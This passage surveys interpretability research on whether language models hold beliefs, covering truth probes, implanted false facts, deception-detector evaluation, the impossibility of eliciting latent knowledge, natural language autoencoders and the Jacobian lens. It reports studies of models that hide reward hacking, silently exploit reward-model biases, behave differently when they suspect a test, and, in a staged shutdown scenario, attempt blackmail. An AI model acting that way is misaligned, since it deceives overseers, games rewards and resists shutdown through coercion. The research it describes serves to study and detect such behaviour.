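In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to avoid this problem by using logic instead of labels. They wanted to find out what a model knows even when it writes something false, for example because it imitates a common misconception. Their method relied on the fact that a clear yes-or-no question can't have both answers, so the probabilities that "yes" is right and that "no" is right should add up to 1.

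For each question they made two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's vector for each. They subtracted the average "yes" vector from all the "yes" vectors, and likewise for "no", so that a probe couldn't simply detect the last word. Then they trained a linear probe to turn each vector into a probability while keeping this penalty low:

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]²

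The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises hedging, because otherwise a probe could avoid any penalty by assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

On average across five models and ten sets of questions, this method answered 71.2 per cent correctly, compared with 67.2 per cent when the researchers chose the answer to which the model assigned a higher probability. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the text. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but that of the probe on its vectors stayed above 80. This suggests that a model's vectors could contain the right answer while its output was wrong, although the misleading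 text had little effect on most of the other models.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the logical requirement does very little to single out knowledge. A probe can meet the requirement by detecting any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z. Such a probe would give "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 if the question has a z, and the reverse if it doesn't. The penalty would be zero because each probability is either 0 or 1 and the two always add up to 1, but the probe would only detect the letter z.

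That proof doesn't show that training would ever produce such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They gave Chinchilla, a model from Google DeepMind, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Many probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed", some perfectly.

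In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It also gave her opinion, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was as clear only after Alice repeated her view several times. The review's real sentiment was still visible in the vectors, but Alice's opinion was more prominent. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character in the text thinks.

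### Truth and the word "not"

Probes trained with labels had their own failures. Azaria and Mitchell reported high accuracy in 2023, but their statements, such as "Penguins can fly", contained no negations. That year, Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, even when they trained the probes on other negated sentences, so the probes had picked up something other than truth.

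Marks and Tegmark built their datasets with this failure in mind. Negation helps separate truth from probability, because after "The city of Paris is not in" Llama 2 gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, which makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and the model's probability for the text was 0.85 for ordinary statements about cities but −0.63 for negated ones. On some of the negated sets, probes they trained only to tell probable text from improbable text did worse than chance at identifying true statements, so truth probes that work on both kinds of sentence must rely on something besides probability.

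In the two larger Llama 2 models, truth probes also transferred between very different topics. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly classified over 95 per cent of statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

To test whether the models used these directions, Marks and Tegmark added the direction to the vectors of false statements and asked the model to label them. They measured the gap between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" and calculated

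effect = (gap for edited false statements − gap for false statements) / (gap for true statements − gap for false statements).

An effect of 1 means that the model called the edited statements true as confidently as it did true statements. If the gap were −0.8 for false statements, 0.8 for true ones and 0.56 for false ones after the edit, the effect would be 1.36 / 1.6 = 0.85. The 13-billion-weight model showed an effect of 0.85 with a direction computed from statements about cities and their negations. Subtracting the direction from true statements had an effect of 0.97. The Spanish statements in this test were not used to find the direction.

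These effects are large, but the direction from improbable to probable text, which was a poor guide to truth overall, also had an effect of 0.70 on the same false statements. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this, though truth and probability were very strongly correlated for the Spanish statements. Evidently, a direction can change whether a model labels a statement true or false without representing truth. Marks and Tegmark also concede that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from "commonly believed".

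One plausible explanation for why training on text would produce a truth direction is that it helps a model predict later tokens, since a passage that contains one false statement is more likely to contain others. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false. The network quickly memorised individual facts and more slowly learned to separate true statements from false ones along a direction, which lowered its loss on later tokens.

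This weakens Shanahan's claim that nothing a network learns from prediction could in itself be sensitive to truth. But the separation depends on which statements appear together in the data. A falsehood that appeared regularly in otherwise reliable texts would presumably be grouped with the true statements.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a representation is belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They chose these standards partly because philosophers' theories of belief require them and partly because they make a representation useful to researchers.

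**Accuracy** requires the representation to be right about things the model should know. A belief can be false, but Herrmann and Levinstein argue that if beliefs explain why models do well, many of those beliefs must be true. Davidson's interpreter similarly has to start by assuming that the stranger is mostly right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining. Marks and Tegmark's probes do well by this standard on simple statements. The standard can't be applied to disputed questions, such as whether humans have free will, which are the ones where people would most like to know what a model believes.

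To meet the standard of **coherence**, a representation that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should also handle combined sentences consistently, and mark "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way. Researchers can check some of this without knowing the answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be odd or even, so exactly one of those two claims should be marked as true. The probes of Burns and colleagues and of Azaria and Mitchell did badly when Herrmann and Levinstein rephrased sentences with negations. Even a perfectly coherent representation could track many things other than truth, such as what is true in a particular novel, which can be just as consistent.

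Herrmann and Levinstein also want **uniformity**, meaning that the same way of reading the vectors should work for cities, numbers and job applicants. Marks and Tegmark's results on this are mixed. In the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", but in the 70-billion-weight model they separated in the same direction for both. At one layer of the smaller model, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were at right angles. Herrmann and Levinstein say that this standard is mainly practical, and that a model could track truth piecemeal without any single representation of it. A failure of uniformity is therefore a problem for reading a model's beliefs with one probe, but it is weak evidence that the model has no beliefs.

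Finally, **use** requires the model to rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. Suppose someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the vector for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should stop recommending the umbrella. Marks and Tegmark tested only whether their edits changed the label that the model gave a statement, not whether they changed decisions that depend on the statement. Broader tests are difficult because the right behaviour depends on what the model is trying to do. For example, an honest adviser and a liar both do better with true beliefs, but they use them to say different things.

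By these standards, the probing studies of 2022 and 2023 found something related to truth that affected whether a model labeled simple statements true or false. They didn't show that it affected much else the model did.

### Training a false fact into a model

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained 24 false statements into models and then tested how far the models treated them as facts. The statements ranged from plausible ones about recent events to "egregious" ones, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

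They compared three ways of implanting a statement, mostly in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. The first was to assert the statement in the instructions at the start of a conversation. The second was to edit the weights directly so that the model linked a subject to a new fact. The third was to train the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the statement were true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

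One of the false statements was that cakes are normally baked at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). Slocum and colleagues tested the model on tasks that didn't mention this statement. They asked it to write software for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. Models trained on the documents generally applied the false statements in such tasks, except for the egregious ones. So did models that had only received instructions, but editing the weights directly worked poorly.

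However, the instructed models often abandoned the false statement when it was challenged. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and also had Claude argue against the statement over four turns. The document-trained models mostly kept to the statement and sometimes argued for it in their replies to Claude. Longer reasoning made little difference in Qwen3, a model trained to reason before it answers. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but it still chose 450°F.

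A model could act as if it believed the egregious statements in one setting but not in another. The model trained on the inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that asserted the law, it correctly said the law was false. A dispositionalist would probably call this a borderline case of belief. There may be no better answer to the question of what the model "really" believes about gravity than a list of what it does in each setting.

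To examine the vectors, Slocum and colleagues then trained a standard truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted statements. For most of these statements, the probe classified the false version as true and the real fact as false. It did so for both the document-trained models and the instructed ones, even though the instructed models gave up the same statements when challenged. A standard truth probe therefore seems to respond to what a model accepts for the length of a conversation as well as to what it holds more firmly.

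They also tried a stricter probe on a smaller model. They implanted twenty false and twenty true statements, took twenty other facts that they had not implanted for comparison, and searched for any direction that separated the false statements from the rest. Each time, they trained the probe on 59 topics and tested it on the one left out. The probes caught most of the false statements, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events. A linear probe could not distinguish how the model represented the statements it missed from how it represented real facts.

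Slocum and colleagues caution that a probe's ability to pick out the implanted falsehoods doesn't mean that the model disbelieves them. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have relied on that difference. The probe also responded to features that are active for hypothetical scenarios. This would be more interesting if it meant that the model treated some implanted statements as suppositions.

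For plausible statements, this is much better evidence of belief than a probe alone, because the same training affected what the models said, the software they wrote and the estimates they made. These results still need to be connected with the vectors. The direct test would be to shift the vector for the baking temperature back towards 350°F and see whether the oven software changed too.

### Finding out what a model believes

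Slocum's team at least knew which statements it had trained into its models. To test a lie detector, researchers need examples of a model saying something it doesn't believe, and they have to know what the model believes to label them. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't yet have such examples.

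A common way to test whether a model lies is to establish what it believes in one conversation and check whether it contradicts this in another. This assumes that the model has the same belief in both conversations. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, it kept claiming to be Qwen and was hard to persuade otherwise. They didn't see the same effect when they told it to pretend to be Qwen. They think the first instruction may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its false answer was honest.

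Other tests may unintentionally prompt the model to write fiction. In one, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent whose facility may have had a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro told him it was, but also described the agent's ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. The test's scoring would count this as dishonest, even though a novelist isn't lying when writing a character who lies.

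Training a false belief into a model doesn't avoid the difficulty, because researchers still have to check whether the training worked. Smith and colleagues cite Slocum's results as a good example of how much checking this takes.

An observer can infer beliefs from actions only with some idea of the desires behind them, as with the van's detour. Smith and colleagues note that people watching a dog can assume it wants food, then infer what it believes about the food from where it looks. With a language model, observers are unsure of both its beliefs and its desires. In an ordinary conversation the model produces only words, so they also can't check whether it acts against what it says. Agents that write and run code provide more evidence. Some vagueness would remain even with more evidence, as it does with people. Someone who says he left his keycard at home may have no definite belief about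 whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket.

Smith and colleagues take roughly Dennett's view of belief, which allows a model to have beliefs without anything inside it that marks statements as true. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often play a certain kind of attack without containing anything that represents that attack. If models track truth similarly, probes could fail to find a representation of truth even if we could predict the models' behaviour well by attributing beliefs to them.

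### Feedback and honest answers

Researchers might avoid these problems by training models to report their beliefs honestly, though Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a large class of training methods can't guarantee honest reports. Latent knowledge is their term for a system's knowledge of facts that the people asking can't observe for themselves.

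They define an answer as truthful if it is correct, and as honest if it is the system's best guess. In symbols, the answer y to a question about Y is honest if

P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = y′ | observations) for every other possible answer y′,

where P stands for the system's own probabilities. A football referee who wrongly thinks that his linesmen have taken bribes may overrule their correct report and give a player offside. His decision is honest but not truthful.

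Suppose developers train a system to say whether programs are correct, and a human engineer marks its answers, judging all 1,000 training programs correctly. A capable, honest system would get full marks. So would a system that answers whatever the engineer would believe, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator. Both systems are later shown a program with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest system answers "incorrect", but the simulator answers "correct" because the engineer would believe the program is correct. The training marks could not have favoured either system. The myth about brains posed the same problem for the truth probe, but here the developers may have no example that separates the two systems, because they would have to spot the bug themselves.

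The theorem generalises this example. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between systems that perform optimally in training may produce the simulator. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs optimally is a simulator, because an honest one loses marks whenever the evaluator is wrong.

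The proof assumes that the system has beliefs, in the form of a model of causes and effects, so it is not evidence that language models have beliefs. It also assumes that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that the system is never mistaken about what it observes, and that questions refer to those variables unambiguously. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that an advanced system might not share human concepts, which would make even defining an honest answer harder.

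The most important assumption is that training is indifferent among all the networks that would earn full marks. Real training doesn't pick among them at random, and it may favour some that are simpler or easier to reach in small steps. If honest reporting is simpler than modelling an engineer's blind spots, training could usually produce it. The theorem shows only that training may produce the simulator, not how often. It also doesn't rule out methods that reward a system for what happens inside it as well as for its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest providing such feedback with interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings.

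Feedback of that kind would need a probe that finds the system's own estimate rather than its model of the evaluator's opinion. A probe can easily find the wrong one, as Farquhar's probes did when they found Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Developers could first test such a probe with an evaluator chosen to be less expert than they are, so that they can identify the mistakes the evaluator misses.

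## Can activation vectors be read as thoughts?

If researchers find that the concept of war is active inside a language model, they still don't know whether the model believes there is a war, fears one or wants one. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that such attitudes are what people most need to know about an AI system. A system that believes a war has started and a system whose goal is war both represent war, but only the second is trying to bring it about.

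Knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't enough to tell which proposition it represents. The concepts *kill* and *humans* could be active both in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". Researchers therefore need to find the whole proposition, and then the attitude the system takes to it, such as believing it, aiming to make it true or merely supposing it.

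A truth probe looks for one attitude, belief, towards statements that a researcher has chosen beforehand. Chalmers wants something more open-ended, which he calls thought logging. A second system would monitor the first and list its attitudes as they arise, including ones nobody expected. In his example, the log of a chess program has four entries:

1. Goal: to win the game.
2. Judgement, with a probability of 0.8: moving the queen to f8 will win.
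3. Goal: to move the queen to f8.
4. Action: the move itself.

A complete log is probably impossible, because anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. Chalmers would settle for logging the most important attitudes, or those active at a given moment. He expects a network's active attitudes to be in its activation vectors and its standing attitudes to be in its weights. A belief about the capital of France, for example, would be a standing attitude while nobody is asking about France.

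The methods available when Chalmers wrote fell well short of this. One of them, the sparse autoencoder, describes an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. In 2024 Anthropic used one with 34 million directions on Claude 3 Sonnet and found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge. Chalmers thinks such a tool could log concepts, but "Golden Gate Bridge" isn't a proposition, and he found no clear evidence that the method picks out goals or probabilities. Feng and colleagues got closer to propositions with probes that detect which concepts a network has linked, for example that Greg lives in Italy and not in France. Those probes worked only for the kinds of facts the researchers had specified.

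In 2026 Anthropic published two methods that turn vectors into words without anyone choosing the topic first. One refines an older and simpler tool, the logit lens.

### The logit lens

A transformer's matching step normally turns its final vector into scores for the next token. The logit lens applies that step to a vector from a middle layer instead. (A "logit" is a score before the softmax.) For example, a researcher might run the model on a text, take the residual stream at one position after layer 60 of 96, skip the remaining 36 layers, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

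Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and the stored vectors were (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "tax". A middle-layer vector of (1, 3) would score 1 for "spider" and 3 for "tax", so the lens would give "tax" a probability of 0.88.

The method works in late layers because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so a late vector is already close to its final form. Earlier layers may use the same numbers differently. If the remaining layers swapped the two numbers in the example, the final vector would be (3, 1), which favors "spider". Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) found the logit lens useful in practice but less reliable in earlier layers, where its words often make no sense. The paper also tested the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer by matching the model's final output. On problems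 with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to show the answer instead of that step.

### Translating a vector into English and back

A list of likely words is a poor record of a thought. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, try to get whole sentences. A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks, both made from copies of the model under study:

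1. The researchers record one activation vector, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. The first network, the verbaliser, receives a prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with the recorded vector in place of one word's embedding. It writes four or five short pieces of text.
3. The second network, the reconstructor, receives only this description and computes a vector from it.
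4. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt vector is close to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

The method reverses the order of the translation networks of 2014, going from a vector to text and back to a vector. The researchers measure success as

variance explained = 1 − (error of the rebuilt vectors / error of always guessing the average vector),

where the error is the average squared distance from the original vectors. If guessing the average gave an error of 10 and the rebuilt vectors gave an error of 3, the score would be 0.7. On three Claude models, the finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

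The score does not measure whether the verbaliser's text is readable, and in some early runs the text became gibberish while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both networks on summaries of texts, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and later penalised the verbaliser for drifting from the style of those summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries, with instructions to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" where the text ends. The researchers admit that this prompt "leads the witness". The descriptions therefore sound like reports of thinking partly because the verbaliser learned that style from the summaries.

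The descriptions have nevertheless led researchers to discoveries they could check by other means. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka and long before the model wrote any Russian, which suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

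In another case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 beforehand and used that answer instead of the tool's. Tracing which features influenced the output, a separate method, supported this account.

One experiment bears directly on belief. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the instructions at the start of the conversation contained a formula that rewarded even ones. With the formula, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without it, the model always gave an odd one. The researchers took the description of the vector at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference between the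 two to the model's own vector at that position. The model now gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random vector. (They also changed a planned rhyme this way, with success about half the time.)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's "latent belief" about the reward. They also found that the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and they apparently couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a belief, a representation of the instructions and a leaning towards one kind of answer would all respond to the edit the same way. Researchers could try to tell them apart by making the same edit and asking the model whether 42 would earn a reward. The edit should affect the model's answer if it changed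 a belief, but not if it only made the model lean towards odd numbers.

### Descriptions that may be invented

The most serious objection to these autoencoders is that the verbaliser may make things up. It is a complete language model, so it can guess at things the vector doesn't contain and describe them fluently. It does invent details about the text. When the text was a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Such false claims were common, and further training didn't make them rarer.

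Šekrst and Geld argue that training can't be expected to remove false claims from the descriptions, because a description can identify a vector without being true of it. They imagine a description with two parts: that the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the vector. If someone replaced the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt vector, whether or not the claim was true.

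An early result by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, supports them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that his descriptions identified the right vector among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. But simple linear probes were better at classifying the same vectors' contents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the two networks had developed a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so it seems to depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. These controls don't show whether the descriptions are true, because a false description would also keep its meaning in French.

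They also deleted single claims from the descriptions. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim did more damage if it was related to the passage. This is some evidence that truth helps, though the differences were noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that a score that rewarded closeness to the right topic would produce the same order, since true claims are usually the closest. The deleted claims were all about the input text, which anyone can check, and not about what the model was thinking.

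The main evidence for claims about thinking concerns whether a model suspects that researchers are testing it. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as aware if the description of any of the 50 vectors mentioned a test. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing tests. The rate of aware responses was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 actual evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never said it suspected anything. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards awareness and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

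These results show that the vectors differ between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that the difference might come from the artificial style of the prompts rather than a belief about being tested, and none of the three comparisons rules this out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves warn against treating a rate of 20 per cent as the model's estimate of the probability that it is being tested.

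It is easier to rule out that a verbaliser is making up its descriptions when researchers have trained the model to hold information they already know. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models that had learned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's vectors from those of the trained model and had a verbaliser describe the difference. They recovered the word for most of the models, which would have been unlikely if the verbaliser were only writing plausible text. However, the word is a concept, so recovering it doesn't show that a verbaliser can detect an attitude, such as belief or desire.

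Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied something closer to a hidden motive, in a model that had learned from invented documents about 52 supposed biases in the systems that score models' answers. The model had then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, without admitting it. AI agents with access to an autoencoder found out why the model behaved as it did, even without its training data. However, the researchers had made the verbaliser from the altered model, so the verbaliser's weights already contained information from the invented documents. Part of the explanation may have come from those weights. It would still reveal something the model had learned, but not that the vector contained it.

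Anthropic writes in its public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". The technical paper recommends looking for recurring themes, placing little trust in single claims and confirming any finding with another method. This is good advice, but Šekrst and Geld note that it is hardest to follow for hidden beliefs and goals, which there may be no independent way to check.

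### A workspace of words

The workspace researchers avoid a translator altogether and use a corrected version of the logit lens. They make a small change to a middle-layer vector, calculate how the final vector at that position and all later ones would change, and average the result over positions in a thousand texts:

J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h_middle)

J is a table of numbers that shows how much each entry of the final vector changes when each entry of the middle vector changes. Mathematicians call such a table a Jacobian, hence the name Jacobian lens. In the example with "spider" and "tax", J would swap the two numbers. Applying it to (1, 3) gives (3, 1), which gives "spider" a probability of 0.88. Using the logit lens amounts to assuming that the later layers change nothing.

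Because the lens uses averaging, it finds directions that generally make the model more likely to say a word, now or later, whatever the topic. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of vectors that combine a few of these directions, usually 25 at most. They compare it to the global workspace, which one theory of the human brain describes as a shared store of information that many separate processes can use. They take no position on whether a model has experiences.

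In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "soccer" was high on the lens's list. When the researchers swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". This isn't very surprising, since the lens selects directions for their effect on words. The researchers also computed a vector for each concept without the lens, using the model's state just before it answered a request to talk about that concept. Only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance of such a vector lay in the J-space. Swapping this part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.

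A better test uses an intermediate word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", the model can use the word "spider", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 questions with a similar intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Replacing the intermediate word took effect in earlier layers than replacing the answer did, so the direction for "spider" wasn't simply representing the answer "8".

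The same direction can also serve several purposes. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent in response to different prompts. A representationalist would want a belief to have this wide use, which the Othello and planet networks often lacked. But only 76 of 192 swaps of countries, animals, months and numbers gave the intended answer, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength.

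Other tasks bypassed the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space at the positions of the question that followed. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. Whether the altered model believed the passage was in Spanish seems to have no single answer, because its writing fits that belief but its answers don't, a conflict also found in the model trained on a false law of gravity.

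Removing the ten strongest directions at each position also impaired some tasks more than others. In the most severe version, the model failed nearly all questions that required an unstated intermediate step, but it could still judge whether a review was positive and answer multiple-choice questions about facts. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its working, presumably because it could then find the intermediate results in the text.

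According to the workspace study, the lens captures this structure only approximately. The lens shows little of interest in the first third of the layers. It also has one direction per token, so it has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a way of scoring longer expressions, which should help. The workspace researchers also warn that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might not show up in the J-space, since some tasks don't depend on it.

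### From words to attitudes

Longer expressions wouldn't solve Chalmers's problem, because a list of words doesn't record an attitude. The workspace researchers asked models to copy out a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, and "orange" appeared at the top of the lens's list. In a larger set of trials, a concept appeared less often when they told models to ignore it than when they told models to think about it, but more often than when they gave no instruction. "Orange" could therefore be on the list because a model is trying to think about oranges or because it is trying not to.

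Two of the experiments come closer to showing attitudes, because the researchers also changed what the model did. In one, the model was told that it had chosen option A and that the result had made it either happy or sad. It then had to choose between A and B. The lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one, although the prompt mentioned both strategies. When the researchers swapped the directions for these words, the choice reversed in both cases. The directions worked somewhat like intentions, at least for this one choice.

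The other used a staged scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared early on in the lens's list. The researchers removed the directions for these words, and related directions, from the layers where the workspace operates. The share of runs in which the model said the situation was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none of 180.

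This answers part of Šekrst and Geld's objection about awareness of tests. The directions respond to artificial prompts, but they also affect what the model says about its situation and how it acts, as a belief that the situation is fake should. But removing the concept of fakery isn't quite the same as changing a belief, since a model without the concept may be unable to consider whether its situation is fake. A more precise edit would keep the concept and change only whether the model applied it to these emails. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused to blackmail anyone, on the grounds that it would be wrong.

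### Asking the model what it notices

Researchers can also ask the model itself. In experiments from 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the vector for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the experiments showed that models can sometimes report the concept.

How impressive this is depends on how often a model names the concept after an insertion and how often it reports noticing something when nobody has inserted anything. A model that always reported noticing a thought would never miss an insertion, but its reports would not help us tell whether there had been one.

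In a variant of the experiment, the workspace researchers told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and wrote the start of its reply, in which it claimed to have detected one. With no insertion, the most likely next word was "elephant". When they inserted the direction for "lightning" while the model was processing the user's message, it named lightning instead, but only at the point where it had to say what it had detected. Such insertions worked in a majority of trials. The researchers then disabled the 1 per cent of attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention within a layer) that seemed to pass such content between positions. The rate of correct reports fell from 54 to 9 per cent, while disabling random heads did not lower the rate.

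The model's report therefore depended on its internal state and wasn't only a guess about what the researchers wanted to hear. But the researchers had already written the claim of detection, and "elephant" would have been a false alarm. This variant tests whether a model can name an inserted concept once it has to name something, not whether it would notice an insertion unprompted.

People's reports about themselves have similar weaknesses. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2005 experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers secretly swapped the pictures before asking for reasons, and many people didn't notice and explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. People still have preferences, but a fluent explanation needs checking against other evidence, such as a record of the original choice or, for a model, of the vector that a researcher inserted.

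### How much of the thought vector survives

The new methods revive much of Hinton's idea that a vector can capture a thought. A single activation vector can contain enough information for a verbaliser to write several informative sentences, and some of that information is a step that the model uses in its reasoning but doesn't write out. Hinton inferred such vectors from what models wrote, whereas these researchers could change the vectors and observe the effect.

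But no single vector contains everything the model is thinking, even at one moment. In the model with the hidden motive, descriptions from an autoencoder at a layer just before the middle mentioned the systems the model was exploiting. Descriptions from an autoencoder at a later layer named particular biases but not the motive behind them. In the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, while the descriptions of vectors at neighbouring tokens contained no sign of suspicion. A researcher who looked at only one layer or one token could easily conclude that the thought was absent.

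A vector also isn't labelled as a belief or a goal. For Chalmers's chess program, a lens might list "queen" and "win", and a verbaliser might output that the program wants to win and expects the queen move to win. The verbaliser would have supplied the words "wants" and "expects", and a good reconstruction wouldn't show that they were right. To check "expects", researchers could alter the vector so that the queen move no longer seemed to win, and see whether the program looked for another winning move. If it still played the queen to f8, the vector probably wasn't its reason for the move.

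## Can a model plan beyond the next token?

The chess program in Chalmers's example moves its queen in order to win later. Some critics think a language model can't do anything like this, because it commits to one token at a time and never decides where the text is going. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, report a growing belief that such a model is merely an impressive "improv artist". If so, it could hardly have goals, since a goal usually involves more than the next word.

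The argument tends to run together three claims:

- The model produces its output one token at a time.
- Pretraining rewards the model only for predicting the next token.
- The model's computation looks no further than the next token.

A model does output one token at a time, but this doesn't limit what it computes before each token. A person typing also produces one letter at a time, often with the whole sentence in mind. Critics add that mistakes build up. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that this shows only how a model might fail to carry out a plan. The model may still have learned a good plan, and software that checked the model's output and backtracked after mistakes could recover it.

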